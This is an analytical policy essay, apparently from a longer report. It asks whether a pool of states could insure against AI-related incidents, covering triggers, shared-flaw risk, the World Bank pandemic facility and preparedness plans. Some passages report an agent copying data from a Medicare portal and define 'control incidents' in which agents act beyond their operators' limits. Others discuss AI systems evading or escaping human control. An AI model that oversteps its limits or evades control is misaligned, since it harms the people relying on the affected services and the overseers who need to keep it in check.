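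A breach by a known company's agent, unlike a hurricane, also leaves someone to hold responsible. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). If such an agent did serious damage, a state could seek compensation from the developer, and a pool would mainly provide money until the claim was settled.

### What a shared flaw does to the saving from pooling

In October 2026, several governments had to shut down websites because of the same software. AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) reported that security companies using AI had found two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about three-quarters of the websites whose language can be identified. Details leaked on 20 October, a day before the fix was due. Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble*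 (2026) reported that the Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments took sites offline. The flaws also affected government sites in Belgium and Australia.

The damage to governments seems to have been small. By the next day, many of their sites appeared to be working normally, and Britain reported no effect on its large public-facing critical services, according to Hays Post's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). But the damage could have been worse, since Amazon had detected an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix came out.

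In the earlier example of ten states, each had a 5% chance of losing $20m in any year, and a pool with $60m could pay every claim in all but about one year in a thousand. If one percentage point of that 5% comes from a flaw in software that all ten use, each state's expected loss is still $1m a year. But about once in a hundred years the pool will owe $200m, and with $60m it can pay each state only $6m of its $20m claim.

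To be as safe as before, the pool would have to hold the full $200m. At a 6% cost of capital, each state's premium would rise from $1.36m to $2.2m, which is what it would pay to insure alone. Pooling would then save nothing, even though four-fifths of each state's risk is still independent. Even a rare shared flaw would have this effect if it struck more often than about once in a thousand years, because the members had agreed to accept a shortfall only that often.

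The pool could instead cap its total payout for any one shared event at $60m. The premium would then be about $1.2m, and each state would keep full cover for attacks that hit it alone. This seems the most sensible design, but members would have the least cover in a year when all of them were hit and none could help the others.

Reinsurers would help less than they do with storms, because a software flaw can affect systems everywhere at once. The PHP flaws affected servers in the Caribbean and Japan on the same day. A pool might do better to recruit members that use different software, much as CCRIF benefits from covering islands that are far apart. This would be hard with AI models, because only a few companies make the leading ones.

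### What should trigger a payout?

Insurance needs triggers that are measurable and transparent, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. It gives the example of a magnitude 7.3 earthquake in Port Vila, the capital of Vanuatu. Everyone has access to the same seismological data, so everyone can agree whether the earthquake happened. AI incidents have no equivalent of a seismometer. A pool could pay according to how long a service was down, whether the government declared an emergency, or whether a panel found that AI had caused the harm.

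#### Hours of downtime

Downtime is the closest of these to wind speed, because an independent company can test a customs or tax website every minute and record when it stops responding. But the insured government can also take the site offline itself. Belgium's foreign ministry took its websites down over the PHP flaws, although the national cyber security centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites. This was sensible, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told organisations to patch their systems immediately or take them offline.

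If a policy excluded precautionary shutdowns, governments would have a reason to leave vulnerable sites running, but if it covered those shutdowns, a government could increase its payout by keeping a site closed.

The pool can limit the incentive to stay offline by paying less than the downtime costs. Suppose a day without the customs system costs the government $1m and the policy pays $0.4m. The government then loses $0.6m for each day it delays repairs. But if the pool has overestimated the cost, and a day offline costs only $0.3m, the government gains $0.1m for each day it delays. The pool should therefore cover only services that ministers badly want restored, such as payroll, customs, benefit payments and hospital systems.

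Using downtime to measure losses also creates basis risk, because some losses occur while a system is still running. The Medicare portal kept running while the agent copied its data, and went offline only when the government closed it about three months later. A faulty model could also wrongly reject thousands of benefit claims while the website worked perfectly.

#### A declared emergency

A declaration is easy to verify, but the government that makes it also wants the money. The World Bank already uses declarations to release its contingent credit for disasters. That is safer than using them for insurance, because a government has to repay credit but not an insurance payout.

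Some governments may instead put off a declaration because it would reveal their poor security. Costa Rica declared an emergency about three weeks after the Conti attack began, when a new president took office. The pool could require both a declaration and a minimum number of hours offline. That would stop governments from declaring emergencies just for the money, but it would also mean more missed payouts.

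#### A finding by a panel

A panel of experts could decide from the evidence whether AI had caused the loss. It could catch a faked outage and recognise harm that a measure of downtime would miss, but it would be slow. It might have to judge cases like the outages of November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) described failures between 11 and 17 November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the NSA, among others. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the failures or that they were linked. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and said its outage did not stem from AI.

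The NSA's outage would be the hardest to classify. The agency said an internal network had gone offline during routine maintenance. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed the PHP alert, after which some systems did not come back up as expected. AI had helped find the flaw, people had installed the patch, and then the network had failed. Lawyers could argue for months over whether this was an AI loss, and also over whether it belonged to the October event, which would matter if the pool capped its payout for each shared event.

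Disputes over the cause of a cyberattack can last for years. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4bn from its insurers after malware called NotPetya hit its computers in June 2017. Insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and the last of them settled in January 2024.

A panel would also need evidence that only the AI developer has. Australian ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September, 12 days after its email. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. A developer facing possible criminal charges might want its lawyers to check every document before a panel saw it.

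If the members chose the panel, its experts would have the same conflict of interest as African Risk Capacity's Governing Board. The pool would do better to pay within days, based on measured downtime, and have a panel study the cause afterwards. The panel could then decide whether to recover money from a developer, or from a government that had faked an outage.

### The World Bank's pandemic facility

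The World Bank has tried parametric cover for a danger that crosses borders. It launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after donors were slow to respond to Ebola in West Africa. The facility had a cash fund for smaller outbreaks and, from 2017, up to $425m of insurance for the world's poorest countries. Investors supplied $320m through catastrophe bonds like the one that paid Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa. Insurance companies covered the other $105m, and donors paid the premiums.

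#### The trigger

For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions for a payout:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries eligible to borrow from the Bank;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases;
- the number of cases was growing exponentially, as calculated by an outside firm.

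The insurance did not pay for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. The outbreak had killed 1,700 people there by July 2019, far more than the 250 deaths required for a $45m payout. But *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rules also required 20 deaths in a second country, and neighbouring Uganda had recorded only a few. The facility's cash fund gave $50m for that outbreak and $11.4m for an earlier one. Congo had to submit a response plan when it requested money from the fund.

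The second-country rule was meant to separate a local outbreak from a pandemic, but it made a country more likely to be paid if it failed to contain the disease. An AI insurance policy that paid only after an attack had spread to several states would have the same fault.

#### The payout in 2020

COVID-19 did trigger the insurance. Under the bonds' terms, the outbreak began on 31 December 2019. The outside firm needed two weeks of data to confirm that cases were growing, which it did in mid-April. On 27 April, almost four months after the start, the facility allocated $195.84m to 64 countries. It had transferred all the money by 30 September.

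That was the most the insurance could pay for a coronavirus. The cover had two layers, and a coronavirus could trigger payment of all of the $150m layer but only 16.67% of the $275m one. Each country received between $1m and $15m, with an average of about $3.1m. Like the ten-state pool after a shared flaw, the facility had to divide a fixed sum among countries that all needed money at once.

The World Bank pointed out that its poorest members had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met, so the money came early by that measure, though countries that could test few people would also have reported few cases. *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*, by the Bank's own evaluators, described the facility's funding as "small and not rapid".

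Delay is especially costly when a problem spreads. The World Health Organization estimated that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5m in the first month. Three months later the cost was $71m, and a month after that it was $490m. Malicious software can spread in hours, so a 12-week wait would make even less sense for an AI-assisted attack.

#### Was it worth the price?

Donors paid $107.2m in premiums, and the countries received $195.84m. The payouts exceeded the premiums only because a pandemic happened within three years. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake". According to Tacheva and colleagues, the campaign group Global Health Advocates estimated before COVID-19 that the facility cost $39m a year for an expected payout of $20m a year. That is $1.95 per dollar of expected payout, compared with the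 $1.35 that Kramer and colleagues found for African drought cover.

The Bank did not renew the insurance when the bonds matured in July 2020, and it closed the facility in April 2021. The facility's failure is strong evidence against complicated triggers and long waits, but weaker evidence against insuring shared dangers at all. A simpler policy could have paid Congo in 2018 or 2019, but it would have cost more, because investors charge more when they are more likely to lose their money.

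African Risk Capacity (ARC) now sells cover for outbreaks and epidemics under its usual planning rule, and Senegal was the first country to buy it. Because ARC insures each country separately, it can pay for an outbreak that stays within one country's borders. No evaluation of the product's payouts has turned up, so it is too early to call it a success. Like the World Bank's facility, ARC has to rely on governments to detect and report cases. The prospect of a payout gives them a reason to report an outbreak they might have hidden, but also a reason to exaggerate it. Laboratory tests can settle many disputes over reported cases, but no comparable test can show whether an attacker used AI.

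### When private insurers will not pay

Most recent work on AI insurance is about companies. Insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty AI tools in 2025, but later that year the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon explained that the industry could afford a $400m or $500m loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. A pool of states could also face many losses at once, and it has far less capital than the insurance industry to pay for them.

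Cristian Trout has made two proposals for the largest losses. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends copying the rules for nuclear power. AI developers would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, even if they had not been careless, and would have to carry insurance for that liability. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) deals with losses too large for any private insurer. The government would promise to cover them and would charge developers a fee based on how risky their work was.

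The best argument for such a fee is that it gives developers a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little to fear from being sued over one, but it could lower its annual fee by taking more care. That incentive would be useful even if the catastrophe were so bad that nobody could collect compensation.

The main objection is that nobody knows what to charge, and a government that charges too little subsidises the danger it wanted to reduce. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and reward honest answers. But suppose the catastrophe would cost $1tn and the fee equals the expected loss. The fee is $1bn if the experts put the chance at 0.1% a year, but only $100m if they put it at 0.01%. There is no record of past catastrophes to check these estimates against.

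These proposals would do little for a small state whose hospitals had stopped working. They require payment from developers and from the governments that can regulate them, which for most of the leading companies means the United States or China. A government in Africa or the Caribbean cannot charge those companies a risk-based fee unless it has some way to make them pay.

A government can be an insurer of last resort because it can borrow and raise taxes after a disaster, but this works only if most of its economy survives. Grenada after Hurricane Ivan and Jamaica after Melissa both needed outside money. If an AI failure hit a whole region at once, credit arranged in advance with a large lender would probably be more useful than a regional pool, because the lender could draw on money from countries that were still functioning. If the failure were global and severe enough, there might be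 no such countries, and then neither a pool nor a lender could pay.

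## Would cover induce states to prepare for AI emergencies?

A regional pool could probably persuade some small states to write and practise a preparedness plan for detecting, containing and recovering from a serious AI-related incident. It would have almost no influence on the states that host the leading AI developers. There appears to be no proposal for a pool in which states insure one another against AI losses, so the case for one rests on an analogy with the African and Caribbean pools, ARC and CCRIF.

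*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) comes closest. It raises the possibility of copying the layers of nuclear insurance, in which private insurers pay first, national funds cover the remaining losses, and states jointly back both. It also warns that government-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits.

Most other proposals would insure companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favours a mutual in which the leading AI companies insure each other, partly because each now has a reason to leave safety research to the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) would make developers buy catastrophe cover, and suggests that a specialist insurer could fit into the government's emergency plans. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI site, is nearest to ARC in spirit. It urges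 insurers to require proper risk management before fully covering a business, as they already do for cyber insurance.

### What the plan would contain

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early study of the American government, looked at three dangers: an AI system that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and a publicly available model that helps someone build a biological weapon. A small state with no AI developers has no model to steal. Its plan would mostly be about keeping services running when an attacker uses AI against them, or when a foreign model they depend on fails.

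Published work and current government plans point to six parts:

| Part of the plan | What officials settle beforehand | A simple test |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible authority | Who leads, and what counts as an emergency | Describe an unclear incident and time the decision |
| Incident reporting | Who must report what, and how soon | Send a mock report and see when it reaches the authority |
| Contacts with developers | Named people on both sides | Telephone them at night |
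| Powers to isolate systems | Who may disconnect a system, and under which law | Disconnect a test system |
| Backup services | How payroll, customs and hospitals would keep working | Run one of them from its backup for a day |
| Exercises | How often to practise, and who fixes the faults | Check whether the last exercise's faults are still there |

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for the American research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that the triggers be set in advance, so that emergency powers start automatically, and that courts limit how the government uses those powers.

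A reporting rule needs to define an incident. In October 2026, three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. An action does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into it. That exclusion makes sense for a developer who wants to know why an agent misbehaved, but a government's plan should cover both cases because a hospital is just as badly off in either.

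In the Medicare breach, a list of named contacts might have saved most of the nine days that OpenAI's warning took to reach the prime minister's office. But OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 days before it sent the warning, and a government can shorten that delay only if developers have a duty to report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes such a duty. Developers would agree in advance what counts as an incident and promptly notify a government agency, which would contain the damage and then recommend better defences.

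Isolation and backup depend on each other. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes circuit-breakers, which act automatically when systems interact in ways nobody intended, from step-by-step escalation against an AI that is trying to evade human control. A small state could install circuit-breakers in its own agencies, but it can't switch off a data centre abroad. Cutting the network might also stop hospitals from working. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be readier to order a shutdown if they know the country can cope with it. That is a good reason for a pool to give backups more weight than the rest of the plan.

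### How prepared governments are

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries, using public information up to 31 August. Sixteen had fairly stable arrangements for spotting risks, and about 40% had them for responding to and recovering from incidents. Only seven had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises with them, and only six for reporting incidents and near-misses.

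These scores are probably too high, since a published procedure may not work. They are also weak evidence about the likely members of a pool, because the sample includes only three African countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa) and no Caribbean island.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor and prevent, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In the United States, CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) called for a lead agency, contingency plans, regular exercises and a review after each incident. The American agencies' practices of October 2026 include drills and severity scores, but are voluntary and apply mainly to organisations that train or test AI agents.

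*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from Britain's Cabinet Office on 12 October, announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Attackers then struck the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI. A bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the government has promised only to review whether the new rules should cover its own services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

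#### Arrangements between states

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing confirmed it the next day. The statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't specify who will run the channel, what would trigger a call or how quickly the call would be made. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was due to meet by November. A channel between the two leading AI powers could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it gives no other country a right to a warning.

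Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

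None of these calls for a government to have its own emergency plan. The Compact could still make such plans more useful, because a small state can't respond to an incident that a developer hasn't disclosed.

Other arrangements provide parts of an emergency response. The World Internet Conference lists the OECD's common format for incident reports and a network of government AI institutes that test models together. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. None of these, as described there, pays a state after an incident or rewards it for having a plan.

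### Three states and one policy

As with the premium discounts, a state prepares if its own benefit plus the pool's reward is at least the cost of preparing, or *b* + *S* ≥ *c*. The numbers below are invented, and all are yearly.

Suppose the earlier ten-state pool offers each state the same $20m policy and caps its total payout for an attack on all ten at $60m. Each state has a 4% chance of being attacked alone, in which case it receives $20m, and a 1% chance of being attacked with the others, in which case it receives $6m. The expected payout per state is $0.86m. Adding $0.36m for capital gives a premium of $1.22m.

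The states differ in how much they need the cash. A small state that uses foreign models may be unable to borrow in a crisis, so it values a dollar of fast payout at $2. A middle power with large digital services values it at $1.50. A state that hosts leading developers can borrow cheaply at any time, so it values it at $1.

| | Small state | Middle power | Host of leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
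| Cost of preparing, *c* | $1.4m | $200m | $2,000m |
| Own benefit, *b* | $1.0m | $180m | $1,500m |
| Shortfall, *c* − *b* | $0.4m | $20m | $500m |
| Value of the cover | $1.72m | $1.29m | $0.86m |
| Value minus premium, *S* | $0.50m | $0.07m | None, so it does not buy |
| Does the cover make it prepare? | Yes | No | No |

Without cover, the small state would not spend $1.4m on preparing to gain $1.0m. With cover it gains $1.5m, which is just enough for it to prepare. If insurers added 10% to the premium because nobody knows how often AI-assisted attacks will happen, the state would no longer prepare.

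A policy from a pool the size of CCRIF would be too small to matter to the middle power. Even a $200m policy, the largest that CCRIF sells, would give an *S* of only about $0.7m at the same rates. By comparison, Britain's latest Budget put another £500m into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The host would lose $0.36m a year by joining, even if preparing were free. It can pay for the losses from its own disruption, and it would be insuring states that can't borrow as easily.

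### The wrong states respond

The host's decisions affect everyone else. Its $2bn a year includes supervising the developers. Suppose this saves other countries $3bn a year, in addition to the $1.5bn it saves the host. The spending would then leave the world $2.5bn a year better off, but the host would lose $500m a year. Because the host counts only its own savings, it does too little. This is Olson's problem, and solving it would take a reward of at least $500m a year.

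So the states that a pool can most easily influence are not the ones whose choices most affect global AI risk. A well-run pool of twenty small states could get benefits paid and ships cleared after an attack without making the next dangerous model any less dangerous.

Most proposals for changing developers' behaviour would work inside the state that hosts the developers, and a foreign pool can't impose them. Trout would charge developers a fee based on their risk, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds designed to reward higher safety standards. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a US federal backstop for losses too large and too connected for private insurers to cover.

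A pool might have a little influence over foreign AI developers by acting for its members jointly. A developer that has to warn many small governments may not know whom to call in each, so the pool could run one round-the-clock contact point for all of them. Members could also refuse to buy AI services from companies that wouldn't agree to use the contact point. But a group of small islands doesn't spend much, so losing their business might not matter to a leading developer.

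### A pool that takes the best parts of both

The existing pools suggest a design with four steps.

**States should need an approved plan before they can buy cover.** ARC's mix of training and a plan requirement seems to have improved planning and coordination between ministries. As at ARC, a body other than the insurer should approve the plan. That body should approve a broad list of uses for the money, including technicians, temporary staff, replacement equipment and emergency payments to households. Malawi's narrow plan ruled out a sensible use of its 2022 payout, and an AI incident is harder to foresee than a drought.

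Malawi and Madagascar had approved plans but lacked the up-to-date lists or payment systems to carry them out. A trial exercise would have revealed this. The pool could agree with the government on a two-month window for the exercise without naming the day. It would then ask officials to run one month's payroll from the backup and reach their contact at an AI developer. A state might pass if it completed the payroll within three days. A state that failed could try again, just as ARC lets states resubmit their plans.

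Once an independent monitor had recorded the agreed hours of downtime, the pool would pay without a second approval. This would avoid delays like the one in Mauritania in 2022, which lasted more than three months. The exercise makes it safer to drop the second approval, because the pool has already seen the government do the work.

The government would be audited afterwards. It would have to report within six months, as CCRIF's members must, and could not renew its policy until it did. That condition should prevent the missing reports that ARC has had. The audit would also look for faked outages and record what had failed, so that the next plan could fix it.

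Neither ARC nor CCRIF combines all four steps, and a government might accept each one separately but balk at the whole package. A cheap pilot could run the exercise with five or six willing states before anyone raised capital. RAND has built exercises in which participants play senior American officials who must advise on an AI crisis, and a regional version could start with a failed payroll system. If most of the states found problems they were willing to pay to fix, they might not need the insurance. If they lost interest once they saw the likely premium, the founders would have avoided a large expense.

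Timing may matter more than design. Caribbean leaders asked for CCRIF after Hurricane Ivan, and demand for an AI pool may also come only after a disaster. Chatham House advises governments to draft agreements before a crisis, when they have time to argue about the details. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, for which a full American-led draft had existed for years. States could settle the rules of a pool now and open it when enough of them wanted to buy cover.

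### Objections

#### Plans written for show

A ministry could hire a consultant to write a good plan and then forget it. Countries' health system scores were a poor guide to how well they coped with COVID-19, and there is no reason to expect written AI plans alone to be a better guide. West and Gologorsky (2026), in *Train as you fight*, make the same complaint about government cyber plans and call for realistic, military-style exercises.

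The exercise deals with much of this but not all. A government could prepare its payroll system because it expects the test there, and neglect its hospitals. The pool should therefore choose which service to test at random from the list in the policy. A drill also wouldn't show whether a minister would disconnect the customs system on a busy day, when importers would complain.

#### Premiums paid by donors

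Donors already pay a large part of ARC's premiums, and an AI pool would probably need them too. If uncertainty adds $0.2m to the small state's premium, *S* falls to $0.3m and the state is $0.1m short of preparing. A premium subsidy of $0.1m would be enough. Paying half of the premium, the usual share in the African Development Bank's programme, would cost donors $0.71m. Without insurance, they could get the same plan by paying the state's $0.4m shortfall directly.

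Insurance is therefore a cheap way to get a state to prepare only if the state is willing to pay almost the full premium itself. Where it isn't, donors who care about the preparedness plan should fund backups and exercises directly, rather than through the pool. That would not give the state fast cash after an attack, though, which donors may also want.

#### Confidential security information

An AI plan is more sensitive than a drought plan. A drought plan identifies where hungry people are likely to be, while an AI plan lists the systems the country can't do without, who can switch them off and how long the backups last, all of which an attacker would want to know. A regional office that held twenty such plans would be an obvious target. Members might also not trust each other with their plans, which matters if they fill most seats on the board, as they do at ARC.

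The government could send the pool only an outline of its plan and keep the details in the country. Inspectors would read them there and take away only a pass or fail result and the times from the exercise. This should satisfy most finance ministries, though perhaps not every intelligence service. Checking would be weaker, because nobody else could later review what the inspectors had seen.

#### Response plans do not make AI systems safer

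This objection is correct, and those running a pool shouldn't claim otherwise. A backup payroll doesn't make a model less likely to break into a government website. Gruetzemacher separates losses of control that would be extremely costly to reverse from those that would be impossible to reverse, and an insurance payout would not help with the second kind. He also suggests that well-prepared societies might deter an AI system from trying to take control, but nobody has evidence for that.

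It is still worth paying to respond to AI emergencies. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting part of life, in which case countries will need to absorb them however well developers behave. Reports from small states could also help fix faults elsewhere if developers act on them.

The greater worry is that cover makes governments careless. A minister who expects a payout may turn the benefits system over to an AI model sooner, without keeping the staff who could run it by hand. A payout below the full cost of an outage limits this risk, and a plan that requires a working manual backup limits it further.

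### Other rewards for prepared states

A group of states can reserve benefits besides money for members with a preparedness plan. Money may not be the best incentive, because a state pays for insurance every year and in most years gets nothing back.

Of the rewards for preparedness, incident warnings would cost a pool the least money to provide, but withholding them would do the most harm. If a pool knew of a flaw in software that every state used and told only its prepared members, attackers could break into the other states' systems and use them to reach those members. Ordinary warnings should therefore go to everyone. Early, secret warnings, however, help only a government that can act on them without leaking them. Details of the PHP flaws got out a day before the fix was due. A pool would therefore have a practical reason to send early warnings first to states with a named contact and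 a secure line.

Technical help is scarcer. Chatham House proposes cross-border teams of experts, based in the network of AI institutes, to help diagnose and contain an incident. A team can be in only one country at a time, so it has to choose where to go. Helping prepared states first would give governments a reason to prepare, but it would also send the experts where people need them least. A better rule would promise every state help in an emergency and reserve routine benefits, such as training and yearly security checks, for states with a tested plan.

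Access to AI models that find and fix security flaws looks the most promising. In two British pilots, such models helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. Access benefits a state every year, whether or not anyone attacks it. If access were worth $0.6m a year to the small state in the example, it would be a larger reward than the insurance and would cover the $0.4m shortfall by itself.

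Supplying a model that finds flaws for defenders also justifies a condition, because attackers could use the same model. The supplier has good reason to ask who will use it, on which systems, and whether they can repair the flaws it finds. A list of 1,000 unrepaired flaws would endanger a ministry with two technicians. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, but the announcement doesn't require them to have a plan. Adding that requirement would be simple, though poorer states might need help to meet it.

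None of these would tempt a state that hosts leading developers, because it already has the models and the experts. It lacks knowledge of what has gone wrong inside its rivals' companies. Neither the United States nor China can buy a reliable account of a dangerous incident at one of the other's laboratories. If each shared warnings about such incidents only as long as the other did, both would have a reason to collect reports from their own developers, a part of preparedness that no insurance payout would get them to take on. The new channel could carry that exchange, but the announcements don't say that either side has agreed to one.
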